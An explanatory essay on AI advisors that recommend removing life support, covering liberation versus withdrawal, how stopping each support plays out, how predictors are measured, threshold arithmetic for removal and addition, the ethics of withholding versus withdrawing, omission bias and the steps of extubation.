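# How an AI advisor should act when it recommends removing life support

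## What does it mean for an AI to recommend taking away life support?

Life support is any treatment without which the patient would probably die soon, such as a ventilator, dialysis, blood-pressure drugs or a heart-lung machine. Intensive care units start these treatments quickly, often in an emergency, and later have to decide when to stop them. Software now informs that decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that estimate whether a patient can come off a ventilator or who will die. Many of these models predict well on old records, but few have yet led to better outcomes for patients. Here, an AI advisor is software that gives a risk estimate or a recommendation to a person who decides, and does not itself act on the patient.

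In an invented example, a man of 58 has spent six days on a ventilator with pneumonia. His fever has gone and he needs little extra oxygen. This morning he breathed for half an hour with almost no help from the machine. The unit's software puts his chance of managing without the ventilator at 91% and recommends taking out the breathing tube. In the next room, a woman of 71 has been in a coma for six days, since her heart stopped at home. The software puts her chance of waking and living independently at 4%. Her doctors have asked her two sons what she would have wanted, and stopping her ventilator is one option.

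The physical act of removing a breathing tube and switching off the machine may be identical for both patients. The man's doctors would do it because they expect him to live, and they would put the tube back if he became too tired to breathe without it, whereas the woman's doctors would expect her to die and would leave the tube out.

### Liberation, withdrawal and the two errors

*Liberation* means removing support because the team expects the patient to live without it, and *weaning* means doing so gradually. *Withdrawal* means removing support although the team expects the patient to die without it, because recovery looks unlikely or the patient would not want to go on. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients with severe acquired brain injuries* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of withdrawal in which death is "fully anticipated"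 and no equivalent treatment replaces the one removed. It describes withdrawal as a move from curative to palliative care.

Taking a patient off a ventilator is called liberation. *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three decisions: whether the patient is ready for a test, whether the patient passes it, and whether the tube should then come out. The test is a spontaneous breathing trial, usually 30 to 120 minutes under supervision with little or no help from the machine. Taking the tube out is called extubation, and having to put it back is called reintubation. *Diagnostic accuracy of tests for assessing readiness for liberation from mechanical ventilation*, an overview of the available tests, also treats unaided breathing and extubation as distinct stages. The distinction matters because a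 patient can breathe well and still be unable to cough up phlegm.

Hospitals use some of the same words for taking a recovering patient off a ventilator and for withdrawing it from a dying one. In *Machine learning determination of motivators of terminal extubation*, Waldauf, Scales and colleagues (2023) studied 616 adults who died after withdrawal of life support in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. Staff removed the breathing tube in 64% of them, which is called terminal extubation. The alternative, turning the ventilator down with the tube still in place, is called terminal weaning. Local habit mattered more than the patient's condition, with 98% of the Dutch patients extubated against 30% of the Czech ones. "Weaned" and "extubated" can therefore appear in the records of both dying and recovering patients, and a model trained on both without distinguishing them would treat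 two different things as one. Chen and colleagues trained their model only on 5,202 adults who had passed a breathing trial before a planned extubation. This avoids mixing the two groups, but it also means the model's score does not apply to the comatose woman, even if her chart holds most of the same measurements.

Even a breathing trial does not show whether a ventilator is being removed because the patient can breathe without it or because life support is being withdrawn. *Prediction of survival time after terminal extubation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied 140 patients in Taiwan, 57 of whom had a breathing trial in the day before withdrawal. Five of those 57 died within an hour of extubation, compared with 71 of the other 83. For these patients, the trial helped predict how long they would live after extubation.

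Both words describe an expectation, which can be wrong. *Palliative extubation in pediatrics*, a review of children whose teams stopped breathing support at the end of life, reports that 12 of 128 left hospital. Withdrawal differs from *withholding*, which is a decision not to start or increase a treatment. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over, in which European units withheld life support from 15% and withdrew it from 12%.

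Decisions about removing life support can go wrong in two ways. *Premature removal* means withdrawing support from a patient who still needed it or could have recovered with it. *Needless continuation* means maintaining support for a patient who no longer needs it, cannot benefit from it or would refuse it.

If the man's tube comes out too early, he struggles, the team sees it and they reintubate him. This is serious, since failed extubation is associated with longer ventilation and more complications, as de Lazzaro and colleagues note. If the woman's tube comes out too early, she dies, and her death looks just like the one her doctors predicted. If the tube stays in longer than necessary, the man spends extra days sedated and his risk of infection grows. For the woman, it might mean months in a condition she would have hated, or a few more days while her sons decide, which many people would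 hardly call an error. The claim that she "would refuse it" is about her wishes, so a model that perfectly predicted her brain's recovery could still be wrong about it.

### What each kind of support does, and what happens when it stops

The cost of a wrong recommendation depends partly on how long staff have to notice it.

A ventilator pushes air and extra oxygen into the lungs and does some or all of the work of breathing. A patient who comes off it too early may start to struggle within minutes or only after a day or two. Chen and colleagues count an extubation as successful only if the patient goes 48 hours without reintubation or non-invasive ventilation, which is breathing support through a mask. After withdrawal of life support, death usually comes quickly. Waldauf and colleagues found a median time to death of one hour, with the middle half of patients dying between about 18 minutes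 and 4.7 hours. Zheng and colleagues found a median of about 47 minutes, but a quarter of their patients lived beyond a day and one lived nearly 17 days. Both studies included only patients who died, so they don't show how many might have survived.

Dialysis clears waste and excess water from the blood when the kidneys have failed. Haemodialysis runs the blood through a filter outside the body, while peritoneal dialysis uses the lining of the abdomen as the filter. When dialysis stops, the harm builds up over days. *Prognostication After Dialysis Withdrawal* (So and Li, 2024) examined the records of 239 Australian patients who died after stopping. The median time from last treatment to death was six days for haemodialysis and four for peritoneal dialysis, and 13% of each group were still alive at two weeks. Haemodialysis patients who still passed urine lived longer. These patients were on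 long-term dialysis, but someone whose kidneys failed last week in intensive care may do quite differently. Still, a few days are often enough to notice a mistake and restart dialysis.

Blood-pressure drugs, or vasopressors, tighten the blood vessels so that enough blood reaches the brain and other organs. Norepinephrine takes full effect within five minutes and wears off one to two minutes after the infusion ends, according to Pfizer's prescribing information, *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP*. Stopping it suddenly may cause blood pressure to fall markedly, so Pfizer tells staff to lower the dose gradually. Vasopressin, another vasopressor, wears off more slowly. *Strategies for discontinuing vasopressin and norepinephrine during the recovery phase of shock* gives its half-life as 10 to 35 minutes. Staff can usually restart the infusion within minutes if someone is watching the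 monitor.

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a heart-lung machine used in intensive care. It drains blood from the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and pumps the blood back. Veno-venous ECMO does the work of the lungs, and veno-arterial ECMO also supports the circulation. Doctors use ECMO as a bridge to recovery, a transplant or an implanted pump, but many patients reach none of these. *Compassionate Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Discontinuation* cites a recent cohort in which 40% of veno-arterial patients were not weaned, and reports that 53 to 76% of ECMO deaths follow withdrawal.

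How quickly a patient dies without mechanical help depends on what the patient's own heart can still do. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* describes two Mayo Clinic series of 14 withdrawals each, all involving implanted devices. Everyone died, within minutes if the device was a total artificial heart and within a day if it was a ventricular assist device, which helps a heart that is still in place. With ECMO, the team can turn the flow back up as long as the tubes remain in the blood vessels. Once the tubes are out, restarting requires another procedure on a very sick patient.

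### Advisors and machines that act

The simplest AI advisor is a *risk score*. Chen and colleagues' model uses routine data from the medical record to predict whether extubation will succeed, and the clinician decides how to use that prediction. A *recommendation* adds a threshold probability above which the system advises removing the tube. Where to set the threshold depends on whether it is worse to remove the tube too early or too late, and by how much. This is a value judgement, even if a programmer makes it by leaving the default at 50%.

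Some tools inform withdrawal without recommending it. *Deep learning unlocks the true potential of organ donation after circulatory death* (Sun, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts how soon a patient will die after terminal extubation. A long interval can damage the organs, so transplant teams want to know in advance.

The loosest form of recommendation comes from a *general language model*, when a doctor pastes in the notes and asks what to do. de Lazzaro and colleagues list documentation, summaries and help with communication as the roles of such models in intensive care, and warn that they can fabricate information. Given the comatose woman's notes, a language model might return a prognosis, an ethical opinion and advice for the family meeting in one fluent paragraph, with no known error rate for any of them.

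Researchers have tested few AI tools in the care of real patients with lung failure. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six studies of 40 to 2,536 patients each. Half of them assigned patients at random, and three of the six reported clearly better outcomes.

A *closed-loop device* goes further than an advisor because it adjusts the treatment itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes how these devices work. Sensors measure something in the body, an algorithm compares the measurement with a target, and the device changes what it delivers. Examples include a ventilator that adjusts oxygen as blood oxygen rises and falls, and a pump that adjusts a drug dose as blood pressure changes.

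Hospitals already use a ventilator mode, INTELLiVENT-ASV, that adjusts oxygen, pressures and breathing rate automatically (Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues, *Beyond equipoise*, 2026). Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, compared it with conventional ventilation in 1,201 patients. Over 28 days, patients spent a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with the automated mode and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

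Unlike an AI advisor, a closed-loop ventilator can lower support breath by breath without anyone approving each step. Some systems fall between the two. *A computer-driven ventilator liberation protocol in pediatric patients* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial in which an algorithm drove the screening and testing done before children were taken off the ventilator. Even an AI advisor works more or less like a closed-loop system if the clinician accepts every suggestion without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias.

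US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which kinds. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that FDA may consider software for time-critical decisions to fail that condition, but that the agency has left "time-critical" unclear. The man's extubation could wait until the afternoon, unlike treatment for a collapsing blood pressure.

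### Who decides

Clinicians normally decide on liberation, with the patient's agreement where he can give it. Withdrawal involves more people. Patients have the right to refuse any treatment, as Abboud and colleagues set out. When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative or legal representative, decides together with the clinical team. This is common in intensive care. In a further Mayo Clinic series in *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, none of the 62 patients for whom somebody requested withdrawal of ECMO had the capacity to decide.

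Families seldom raise the subject of removing life support. *Withholding and withdrawal of care in the ICU of Eastern France* reports that the medical team opened the discussion in 65 of 73 cases and that only nine patients had left written directives. A prediction shown to doctors could therefore influence whether they discuss it with the family at all, before anyone has asked what the patient wanted.

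The software has no legal standing. De Lazzaro and colleagues write that under Italian law, a doctor may be negligent for following an algorithm uncritically or for refusing a validated one without good reason. They hold that withdrawing life support should remain a shared decision, which AI should only support.

### How to measure a predictor

Suppose an AI advisor assesses 200 patients on ventilators, 160 of whom could in fact breathe alone. The numbers are invented.

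| | Could breathe alone | Could not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: remove the tube | 144 | 8 | 152 |
| Advice: keep the tube | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If staff follow the advice, 8 patients who can't breathe alone will have the tube removed (premature removals), and 16 who can will be kept on it (needless continuations). *Sensitivity* is the share of patients able to breathe alone for whom the advisor recommended removing the tube, here 144 of 160, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of patients unable to breathe alone for whom it recommended keeping the tube, here 32 of 40, or 80%.

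A doctor at the bedside needs to know how far to trust the AI's advice. The *positive predictive value* is the share of "remove" recommendations that are right, here 144 of 152, or 95%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of "keep" recommendations that are right, here 32 of 48, or 67%.

An advisor's predictive values depend on the share of its patients who could breathe alone. If a hospital with sicker patients, where only 100 of 200 could breathe alone, used the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity, the advisor would recommend removal for 90 patients who could breathe alone and 20 who could not. Its positive predictive value would drop to 82%, and premature removals would rise from 8 to 20.

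*Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 91 in 100 patients who score 91%, like the man with pneumonia, will manage without the tube. Calibration is different from ranking, which researchers usually measure by the area under the curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its ranking unchanged but make it badly calibrated. According to de Lazzaro and colleagues, reviews of intensive care models for sepsis and acute lung injury report AUROCs from about 0.80 to over 0.90, with weaker results on patients from outside the original data.

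A hospital's records can never fully show whether its decisions to remove or keep life support were right. In liberation, doctors take out the breathing tube because they expect the patient to breathe without it. The hospital learns within about two days whether they were right, because the patient either manages or needs the tube again. If doctors keep the tube in, the hospital must partly guess whether the patient could have managed without it. In withdrawal, doctors stop life support expecting the patient to die, and the decisions to remove are the uncertain ones. Once the ventilator stops and the patient dies, no one can observe whether she would have recovered, so the hospital can't count premature removals.

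## Does advice to remove support call for a higher bar than advice to add it?

Even if a hospital can't count how many removals were premature, it has to decide how sure an AI advisor must be before recommending removal. Most people would want more certainty before taking a ventilator away than before providing one. They are often right, but mostly because of how much harm each mistake would do, and much less because one change removes support and the other adds it.

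### One threshold for both directions

Let *d* be the probability that a patient needs a particular support, *L* the loss if he needs it and goes without, and *H* the loss if he has it and doesn't need it.

| | Needs support | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Has support | 0 | H |
| Has no support | L | 0 |

With support, the expected loss is (1 − d) × H. Without it, the expected loss is d × L. The two are equal when

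d = H / (L + H)

The patient should have support only if the chance that he needs it is above that point. Suppose that going without needed support is nine times as bad as having unneeded support, so L = 9 and H = 1. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. If the chance of need is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 with support and 1.8 without it. The calculation is the same whether the patient is already on a ventilator or waiting for one.

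Pauker and Kassirer worked out this kind of threshold for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The two formulas are the same if L replaces B. The paper applies the approach to blood thinners, where doctors must decide whether to start the drug and whether to continue it after the first few months.

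A single threshold can look like two different bars. With a threshold of 10%, the advisor must be more than 90% sure that the patient can do without support before it recommends removal, but it can recommend adding support when the chance that the patient needs it is just over 10%. Requiring near-certainty before removal is therefore sound when L is much larger than H. If H were larger than L, adding support would require more certainty than removing it.

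For the man with pneumonia, d is the chance that he won't manage without the ventilator, which the software puts at 9%. Nobody doubts that the woman in a coma needs the ventilator to stay alive, but it is uncertain whether staying on it could bring her back to a life she would accept. If she would accept only an independent life, her d is 4%, and L is the loss of that life. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. If d is already the chance of a bad outcome, L has to be the loss when that outcome happens, not that loss multiplied by its probability again.

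### When changing course has its own cost

Taking out a breathing tube uses staff time and unsettles the patient. Putting one in requires sedation and carries risks of its own. Let *s_r* be the cost of removing support and *s_a* the cost of adding it, whichever way the decision turns out. (The harm of a failed extubation belongs in L.) An advisor should then recommend removal only if

d < (H − s_r) / (L + H)

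and recommend adding support only if

d > (H + s_a) / (L + H)

If inserting the tube and removing it each add a loss of 0.3, these thresholds are 7% and 13%. A patient between them should stay as he is, and the man is between them at 9%. Keeping his tube has an expected loss of 0.91 and removing it has one of 0.81 before the added loss, so removal gains only 0.10, which is less than the 0.3 it adds. If tomorrow's score puts his d at 6%, the tube should come out. Another patient with the same 9% who was breathing unaided should not have a tube put in, which is consistent with leaving the first man's tube in place.

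The burdens of switching therefore raise the bar for both removing and adding support. The band between the two thresholds is narrow for a blood-pressure drug, which is easy to restart, and wide on its upper side for a heart-lung machine, which is hard to restart.

Developers need to be careful about what they count as a harm. If a developer included the distress that doctors feel when they stop a ventilator, and so set s_r at 0.9, the removal threshold would fall to 1%, and at 1.0 the advisor would never recommend removal.

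### What waiting is worth

These calculations compare acting now with never acting. A third option is to wait and learn more before deciding, which matters most when removal would lead to death.

If 100 patients in a coma each have an 8% chance that continued support would bring a recovery they would accept, eight would recover and 92 would not. With L = 9 and H = 1, removing support from all of them today results in a total harm of 8 × 9 = 72, while continuing indefinitely results in at least 92, so removal is right on today's information.

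Suppose that within three days a certain brain response will return in 6 of the 8 patients who could recover and in 14 of the 92 who could not. The chance of recovery is 30% for the 20 patients with the response, so their support continues, and 2.5% for the other 80, so theirs stops. The 14 needless continuations add a loss of 14 and the 2 premature removals add 18. The total of 32 is 40 less than the loss from removing support from everyone today.

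The three days of waiting are also a burden. Let *w* be that burden for each patient, and let H cover only the time after the third day. If w is 0.1, the total harm from waiting is 42, which is clearly better than removal today. If w is 0.5, the total is 82, which is worse. The two options are equal at w = 0.4. Three days of deep unconsciousness might be a small burden, but three days awake, in pain and fighting for breath could outweigh any likely gain from waiting.

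With the same figures and w at 0.1, doctors should remove support today only if d is below about 3.7%, instead of 10%. The woman's 4% is just above that, so her doctors should wait. If the three days had a weight of 0.2, the cut-off would be about 5.1%, and they should remove support today.

Waiting is useless when no result could change the advice. If the chance of recovery had started at 1%, the response's return would have raised it only to about 5%, below the 10% threshold.

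*A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting* (Driffield and Smith, 2007) describes the reverse case, in which doctors observe an illness instead of treating it at once and so keep open the option to start treatment later. Continuing life support likewise keeps open the option to stop. That option is worth less for the man with pneumonia, since his doctors can put the tube back, at some risk, if he tires. Taking the tube out is also a way to find out whether he needs it.

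### Are withholding and withdrawing the same?

Withdrawing support from a patient who can't live without it is irreversible, but so is withholding it, because the patient dies either way. Ethicists have argued for decades over whether withdrawing and withholding support differ morally. If they do, the bar for withdrawal might need to be higher for that reason alone.

The *equivalence thesis* holds that, other things being equal, doctors may withdraw a treatment if they could rightly have withheld it, and may withhold it if they could rightly withdraw it. Under the American Medical Association's code, there is no ethical difference between the two. *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2012) cites a survey of guidelines in which 28 of the 29 documents that discussed the matter treated withdrawing and withholding as ethically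 or legally equivalent.

Wilkinson and Savulescu defend the thesis with a fictional patient, Mr W, who arrives with pneumonia and is too drowsy to speak. The consultant learns by telephone that Mr W has a rapidly worsening neurological disease and, according to his wife, would not want intensive care. He decides against admission, then finds that a junior doctor has misunderstood and already put Mr W on a ventilator. The consultant is now reluctant to withdraw it. Yet his intention, the consequence for Mr W and the eventual cause of death would be the same whether he withheld the ventilator or withdrew it. If withdrawing were worse, a doctor who was not allowed to switch off a ventilator might still be allowed to leave it off after a power cut, and it is hard to see why a patient's survival should depend on a power cut.

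The best-known counterexample comes from Sulmasy and Sugarman, in *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent?*. Infant twins, Prima and Secunda, both need the hospital's only ventilator, and the team picks Prima at random. Their parents then arrive and ask the team to treat Secunda instead, because she cries less. Sulmasy and Sugarman think the team should refuse, since starting treatment has given Prima a claim to continue it. Harris (1994), in a reply with the same title, denies that they have shown a moral difference. He objects that the parents' choice would be unjust whenever they made it, so the case compares a fair decision with an unfair one. Emmerich and Gordjin (2018), in *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?*, take a middle position. They argue that the parents' preference would have been a bad but permissible reason for the first choice, but that it can't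 overturn a fair choice already made.

*The Equivalence Thesis and the Last Ventilator* (McGee and Carter, 2021) also argues from scarcity. When two patients compete for one machine, taking it from A always reopens an earlier decision to give it to A, while refusing it to B doesn't reopen any decision. If both have the same chance of surviving, there is no reason to reopen the decision. Many doctors go further and would not reopen it even when the chances differ. Wilkinson and Savulescu asked intensive care doctors in Oxfordshire about a last bed and two patients, one with a 50% chance of survival and one with 90%. If neither patient had the bed yet, 83% of the doctors would give it to the one with the better chance. If the patient with the 50% chance already had it, 9% would move him.

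McGee and Carter make a good case that a prior fair allocation carries moral weight. But *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, their summary of the article, applies this argument to treatment that still benefits the patient and that somebody else needs. The argument gives no reason to set a higher bar for advice to remove support when an AI advisor is assessing only one patient's prospects.

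Ursin (2019), in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, disputes the equivalence thesis more broadly and denies that clinicians who doubt it must be confused or biased. He argues that stopping a treatment actively causes what follows, that patients build plans around treatment they already have, and that a doctor who starts treatment takes on a responsibility. Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019), in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, reply that most legal systems class both withholding and withdrawal as omissions, that an unconscious patient has made no plans around a ventilator, and that doctors are often responsible for a patient well before treatment starts.

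*On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* considers a related objection, that switching off a ventilator kills directly in a way that stopping chemotherapy does not. When death would come quickly, staff have little time to correct a mistake, which is a reason to set L high. But that reason applies equally to a patient who would die within minutes if not put on a ventilator.

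Wilkinson and colleagues accept four kinds of exception, in which other things are not equal, and most of them fit the arithmetic above. A patient's prognosis may have changed since treatment began, which changes d. Removing an implanted device from an unwilling patient requires sedation and surgery, which makes s_r very large. A patient may also feel that he owns something made for him, such as an artificial leg, but no one owns an intensive care ventilator in that way.

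The remaining exception is that the patient or family may see a moral difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment. Many readings of Orthodox Jewish law forbid a physical act that might hasten a dying person's death, and this has led to ventilators with timers that staff must keep resetting. Wilkinson and Savulescu doubt that a timer changes anything morally, but they accept that a believer may prefer one. For a patient who holds this belief, an advisor would have to treat stopping a ventilator and not restarting it as different options.

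### How a high bar can stop doctors from trying

Wilkinson and Savulescu's practical worry is that if stopping treatment is harder to justify than not starting it, doctors may hold back treatment for fear that they won't be able to stop it. For example, suppose the 100 coma patients have just reached the emergency department, with the same 8% chance of recovery and w at 0.1. The total loss is 72 if doctors never start support, 102 if they start it and never stop, and 42 if they start it and review each patient on day three. By this measure, doctors who expect to be unable to stop would do best not to start. All eight patients who could have recovered would then die, whereas six of them would live if doctors started support and reviewed it on day three.

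A stricter bar meant to protect patients from premature removal could therefore leave some of them without a chance of treatment. *Burying our mistakes*, on prognosis after severe brain injury, notes that a policy of treating aggressively first leads to more withdrawals later. Such a policy only makes sense if doctors are willing to carry out those withdrawals.

It is less clear how often doctors decline to start treatment because they fear being unable to stop it, since surveys mostly collect opinions. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite one from 1992 in which 37% of 148 Swedish intensive care staff saw no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of doctors in a recent Swedish survey about critically ill children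 called the two equivalent. Opinion may have shifted, but only 55 of the 360 doctors contacted for the recent survey replied.

### The pull towards doing nothing

Wilkinson and colleagues use the term *withdrawal aversion* for a nonrational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it. They suggest that it may come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. Omission bias is a related tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. These two biases are easy to confuse because leaving things as they are usually requires no action. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* summarises three experiments in which Ritov and Baron separated them. People avoided acting even when inaction would change the current state, and showed no consistent preference for the current state when both options involved action equally.

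Doctors show a similar tendency. Aberegg and colleagues (2005), in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, sent 500 lung specialists one of two versions of the same three cases, and 125 replied. In one case, where the patient had a low probability of a clot in the lung, 71% of the doctors continued with further tests when these had already been ordered and stopping them required action. When no tests had been ordered, 53% chose to start them. In a case of septic shock, 50% chose the poorer strategy when it required no action, compared with 29% when it required action.

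The third case, about tube feeding, showed no significant difference. An earlier report of the study, *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists* (Aberegg and Terry, 2004), explains that both versions of this case offered a choice between acting and not acting. That suggests reluctance to act, more than attachment to the existing treatment. The evidence is modest because three-quarters of the doctors didn't answer and none of the cases involved switching off life support.

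Research outside intensive care finds the same tendency, but not everywhere. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an omission bias of nearly half a standard deviation, with some signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions.

*Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on costly drugs in which 29% of participants accepted withholding a drug and 18% accepted withdrawing it, but the gap was not significant when they answered on a seven-point scale. *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* found that people thought withholding was more problematic than withdrawing in four of eleven circumstances, and less problematic in only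 two. Withholding may seem worse because a patient who starts a treatment at least finds out whether it works.

The number of alternatives that software presents may also matter. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors cases about painkillers and surgery. The doctors left the existing plan in 44% of decisions when offered one alternative and in 62% when offered two or more. In a well-known earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, a second alternative instead made doctors more likely to keep the existing plan.

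An AI advisor's 10% risk threshold for recommending removal may already account for how bad premature removal is. If a doctor who dislikes stopping treatment then waits until the risk falls to 5%, the doctor counts that harm again, and the patient faces a stricter bar than anyone chose.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose an *equivalence test*, in which doctors consider whether they would withhold treatment from an identical patient who was not yet receiving it. In their *escalation reversal test*, a doctor who would neither lower nor raise a patient's support imagines that it is already at the higher level. If she would not reduce it to the present level, she may simply be favouring whatever is in place. Developers could test software in the same way, by entering a patient twice and changing only the current support. The advice should differ no more than the stated switching costs allow. But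 building a fair pair of records would be tricky, because a normal oxygen level means something different when a patient is on a ventilator.

### Can death and burden share a scale?

All of this assumes that L and H can be measured in the same unit. L may be a person's death, and H some weeks of tubes, sedation and lost dignity. One can reasonably doubt that the first is nine times as bad as the second, or that any such ratio exists.

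Still, anyone who acts on a probability behaves as if there were a ratio of L to H, even if they never state it. A threshold of 10% implies that L is 9 times H, and a threshold of 1% implies 99 times. Clinicians routinely weigh unlike harms. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors who may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near-certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch in the lung.

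A stated preference isn't necessarily reliable. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the same people gave more weight to how well a treatment worked when they had to match two options numerically, and more to the patient's suffering when they chose between the options or rated them. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* tested forms on which Chinese patients with advanced cancer recorded the care they wanted. When life extension was already selected, 66% kept it, but only 37% chose it when nothing was selected.

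People also differ in what they value. In the survey *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients*, people on long-term dialysis most often said they would want care focused on comfort if they became seriously ill. Most of those who later died had fairly intensive treatment, whatever they had said they valued. In the formula by Djulbegovic and colleagues, a threshold of 10% becomes 20% for a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much. Welie and ten Have (2014) argue in *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* that forgoing life support is usually the morally safer course, especially when real benefit has become unlikely compared with harm.

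The objection rules out any advisor that uses one fixed ratio for everybody, but it is weaker against one that uses a range of ratios. Leaving aside the value of waiting, the woman's 4% chance would favour removal if L is 9 times H, and continuation if L is 49 times H, which puts the threshold at 2%. The choice depends on values that the software doesn't have, so it should show her sons and doctors the point at which its advice changes. At a 0.5% chance, only a ratio above 199 would favour continuing, so most families could agree without settling on a number.

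None of this applies to a patient who can decide for herself and wants the treatment stopped. Her refusal is decisive, whatever d is and however great a loss others think her death would be.

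## When should an AI advise taking a patient off the ventilator?

Hospitals soon learn whether an extubation has failed, so developers can check an AI's advice on extubation against patients' outcomes. The evidence so far supports software that gets patients tested sooner for readiness to breathe without the ventilator more strongly than software that overrules a passed test.

### Four steps to breathing alone

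Doctors first check whether the patient is ready for a breathing test. *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (Burns, Bosma and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria. The illness that made the ventilator necessary should be improving. The patient should start breaths himself, be able to cough and need little or no blood-pressure medication. His oxygen saturation should stay above 90% while the ventilator delivers less than 50% oxygen at modest pressure. Staff also reduce sedatives, which cloud the mind and weaken the cough.

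The second step is the spontaneous breathing trial. Staff either disconnect the ventilator, so the patient breathes through the tube without help, or leave it connected to give a small push with each breath. They watch for rapid breathing, falling oxygen, a sharp rise in heart rate or blood pressure, sweating and distress. In a large observational study that Burns and colleagues cite, 18% of patients failed their first trial.

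The small push makes the breathing trial easier, so a patient may pass and later struggle. Without it, a patient who would have managed off the ventilator may fail. In a pooled analysis of 40 randomised trials with 6,716 patients, breathing trials with the push led to 7% more successful extubations. A later analysis found no clear difference in reintubation, though with low certainty. An AI advisor needs to know whether the patient passed with or without the push.

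A patient can pass either version of the breathing trial and still fail once the tube is out, because the tube holds the airway open during the trial. Before the third step, extubation, staff therefore check the patient's cough strength, phlegm and alertness. They may also deflate the small balloon that seals the tube in the windpipe. If little air leaks past the tube, the airway may be swollen. *Reintubation in the ICU* (Wakhloo, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) followed 180 patients in an Indian hospital after planned extubation. Of the 27 who needed the tube again within 72 hours, eight had a blocked upper airway or too much phlegm, problems that a breathing trial hardly tests.

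The last step is to watch for failure. In that hospital, 22 of the 27 needed the tube again within a day. Tanaka, Shimomura and colleagues (2023), in *Time definition of reintubation most relevant to patient outcomes*, found that reintubation tended to happen later among 48,082 adults in Japan. Of the 1,849 patients who needed it within five days, 56% needed it in the first 24 hours and 79% within 48. A model that only includes reintubations within 48 hours could record the other 21% as successes.

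### What a failed extubation costs

Studies usually find that 10% to 20% of patients need the tube again, but the figure depends on which patients are studied. Wakhloo and colleagues found a rate of 15%, while Tanaka and colleagues found only 3.8% in a group where half the patients had spent less than 18 hours on the ventilator.

Burns and colleagues estimate that patients who fail extubation are roughly eight to ten times as likely to die as those who succeed. In the Indian hospital, 41% of reintubated patients died before discharge, compared with 8% of the others. In Japan, 21% of reintubated patients died in hospital, compared with 5.5% of all extubated patients.

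Much of this gap probably reflects how sick the patients already were rather than when they were extubated. The reintubated patients in India were on average seven years older, had spent three more days on the ventilator before extubation and scored much worse on a standard measure of illness severity. A failing heart or a new infection can make a patient need the tube again and can also kill him, regardless of when the tube comes out.

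Researchers can adjust for such differences, but only for the ones they measured. After adjusting for age, severity and other factors, Tanaka and colleagues found that reintubated patients died at a rate 52% higher than the rest. This figure can't be compared directly with the raw percentages, because it accounts for time and reintubated patients stay in hospital longer. Wakhloo and colleagues found nearly six times the odds of death after adjustment, but their analysis fitted ten factors to only 23 deaths, and the plausible range was about two to fifteen times.

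Some of the harm linked to reintubation is real. Tanaka and colleagues cite an American study in which 13% of reintubations had complications, mostly low oxygen or low blood pressure, compared with 5% of first intubations. A patient may also get worse while staff decide whether to reintubate. In the Japanese data, patients reintubated on the fourth day had the highest death rate, about 53% higher than those reintubated on the first. Delay may be the reason, or late failures may have different causes. But the fourth-day group had only 111 patients, and those reintubated on the fifth day did not do clearly worse than those reintubated on the first.

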